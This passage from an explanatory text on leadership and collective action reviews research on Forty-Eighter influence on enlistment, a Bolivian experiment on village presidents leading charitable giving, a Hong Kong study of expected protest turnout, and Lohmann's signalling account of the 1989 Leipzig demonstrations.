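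Enlistment rose by 60 per cent in the two weeks after a Forty-Eighter gave a public speech, and by 50 per cent after one enlisted. Dippel and Heblich treat these figures with caution because the Forty-Eighters may have chosen to speak or enlist when other events were already moving people to join. The figures also cannot show whether listeners had learned new facts, changed their values or become more confident that their neighbours would go. The Forty-Eighters' influence continued during the war, as soldiers were less likely to desert from companies that Forty-Eighters commanded.

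### Village presidents in Bolivia

A field experiment can rule out the possibility that leaders chose favourable places or moments. *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2015) reports a 2011 experiment with 580 people in 52 rural Bolivian communities, each with its own elected president. Participants earned 35 bolivianos for answering a questionnaire and could earn up to 45, about a day's farm wage, over the whole meeting. They could then give any part of the money towards environmental books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos per book.

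The books would benefit families whether or not they gave, so each family had a reason to free-ride. An early theory by the economist Hal Varian predicted that a public first gift would make free-riding worse, because the first giver could give little and leave the others to make up the difference.

Jack and Recalde compared three arrangements. In the first, everybody gave privately. In the other two, either the president or a randomly chosen villager announced a gift first, and the rest then gave privately. Nobody could punish or reward the followers for what they gave.

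| Average gift (bolivianos) | Nobody leads | Random villager leads | President leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who leads | – | 10.56 | 14.28 |
| Everyone else | 7.77 | 7.39 | 7.84 |
| Whole group | 7.77 | 7.96 | 8.99 |

When the president led, a group of about six people gave roughly 9 bolivianos more in total, after adjusting for differences between participants. That is almost one book more than the usual four, although the estimate is imprecise. When a randomly chosen villager led, the total did not change.

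In the table's averages, nearly all of the increase came from the president's own contribution. Followers did respond to the president's example, but their responses largely cancelled out in the average. They were 15 percentage points more likely than people in groups without a leader to give at least 10 bolivianos when the president gave that much, and 18 points less likely when the president gave less. An elected leader who sets a poor example can therefore reduce followers' giving about as much as a good example increases it.

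The experiment also tested whether followers learned about the books from the leader's gift. Half of the participants, always including the leader, could inspect the books before giving. Followers who had not seen the books responded more strongly to the president, as signalling theory predicts. But even those who had inspected them gave more after the president gave generously, so status or a wish to reciprocate probably mattered too. According to J-PAL's *Local Leadership and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods in Bolivia*, generous gifts from random villagers influenced only followers who had not seen the books. Random villagers had more influence if they resembled the presidents in traits such as education and wealth.

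These presidents resembled the trusted leader of the basic model. Their neighbours had elected them to an unpaid post that few people wanted, so followers had little reason to suspect their motives. The result may differ where people do suspect their leaders. Jack and Recalde cite research by Beekman and colleagues, who found lower voluntary contributions in communities with corrupt officials. They also cite a study in Bangladesh, where villagers were more likely to adopt new technology when local opinion leaders had all accepted it and less likely when they had all rejected it.

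It is also unclear whether presidents gave more because they were leading. On average they gave much more in public than the typical participant gave in private, but only eight presidents gave privately, too few to compare reliably with those who gave in public. A few presidents were away on the day, which disrupted random assignment in their communities, but the results were similar when Jack and Recalde corrected for this.

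### Students in Hong Kong

Cantoni and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong about the annual march on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. Students who learned that more people planned to protest became less likely to go. The experiment had no leader, but it tested the effect of changing how many people students expected to see at the march, which most leaders try to do with their followers.

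Cantoni and colleagues needed to know what each student believed beforehand, because the same news can move people in opposite directions. Suppose 30 per cent of students plan to march. Learning this would encourage a student who expected 20 per cent and discourage one who expected 40. If the first then stays at home and the second marches, average turnout does not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude the news had no effect.

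Any students who took news of a large turnout as a sign that the cause was good would have been more likely to go, so this cannot explain the result. A wish to please the researchers cannot explain it either, since students would probably have taken the news as a hint to join the march. The students reported their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that they answered sensitive political questions honestly.

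Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. First, students could free-ride, since a march that wins democratic rights wins them for everyone. Second, students expected a larger march to be more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Third, marching with a small crowd may show more commitment than marching with a large one. In line with this, among students who marched, those who had learned that the crowd would be smaller than they expected had friends with more extreme political views than the others did.

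Several other studies cited by Cantoni and colleagues seem to point the opposite way. They found that having peers who took part made Chilean students more likely to protest, and that social networks in Russia and mobile phones in Africa increased turnout. But people in these cases may also have learned when and where to go, or how bad the government was, whereas the Hong Kong experiment isolated the effect of expected turnout.

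Cantoni and colleagues believe that people are more likely to leave protesting to others when a protest is part of a long movement and the government protects basic freedoms, as it did in Hong Kong at the time. A single protest that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat may instead draw people in as it grows. A leader of an established movement who predicts a huge crowd could therefore keep some supporters at home. The same prediction might help a new movement whose supporters fear protesting alone.

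### Leipzig, where the crowd was the message

In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig learned about their government largely from one another. They gathered on Mondays after prayers at St Nicholas Church, so no leader had to tell them when and where to meet. The crowd grew from several thousand in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

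Political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) explains how protest turnout can reveal what no single person knows. In the model, each citizen has a little information about how well current policy is working and decides whether to protest. The political leader, who needs this information, counts the protesters, subtracts the extremists who would have protested anyway, and draws conclusions from the rest.

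The public can reason in the same way. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 100 dissidents who always march. Each of the other 900 marches only if the authorities have treated them badly. A tolerable regime mistreats 10 per cent of these 900 people and a bad one mistreats 40 per cent, so 190 people march under a tolerable regime and 460 under a bad one. Anyone who sees 460 marchers can conclude that the regime is bad, even though each marcher knew only about their own treatment.

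The size of a march is evidence against the regime only if people know roughly how many dissidents there are. If the town had 400 dissidents, even a tolerable regime would face a crowd of 460, because 60 others would join them, so a march of that size would not show that the regime was bad. A government therefore has good reason to describe protesters as extremists, and turnout among ordinary people is more informative than turnout among activists.

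In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann applied this theory to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argued that the early demonstrations undermined the regime by making public how bad it was, and that they later died out because they had less left to reveal. The decline fits her theory, but it also fits the explanation that people stopped marching because they had got what they wanted.

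Other events could explain the growth too. Hungary had opened its border to the West, and the Soviet Union showed no sign of sending troops. On 9 October the police in Leipzig let the march go ahead, so people could expect the next one to be safer. That evening six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur, also issued an appeal for calm over the city's loudspeakers. They did not ask people to march, but their appeal may have made marching less frightening.

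Cantoni and colleagues point out a general weakness of research on movements like this one. Scholars usually choose movements that have already succeeded, and nobody measured what people believed before they marched. Marches that stayed small and taught the public nothing are much less likely to be studied.

The findings from Leipzig and Hong Kong are still compatible, because people in the two cities received different information. The students in Hong Kong received only a figure for how many others planned to march, in a city where large protests were already familiar. People in Leipzig saw a crowd that few had thought possible and police who did not stop it, so each march changed what they knew about the regime as well as what they expected of their neighbours.
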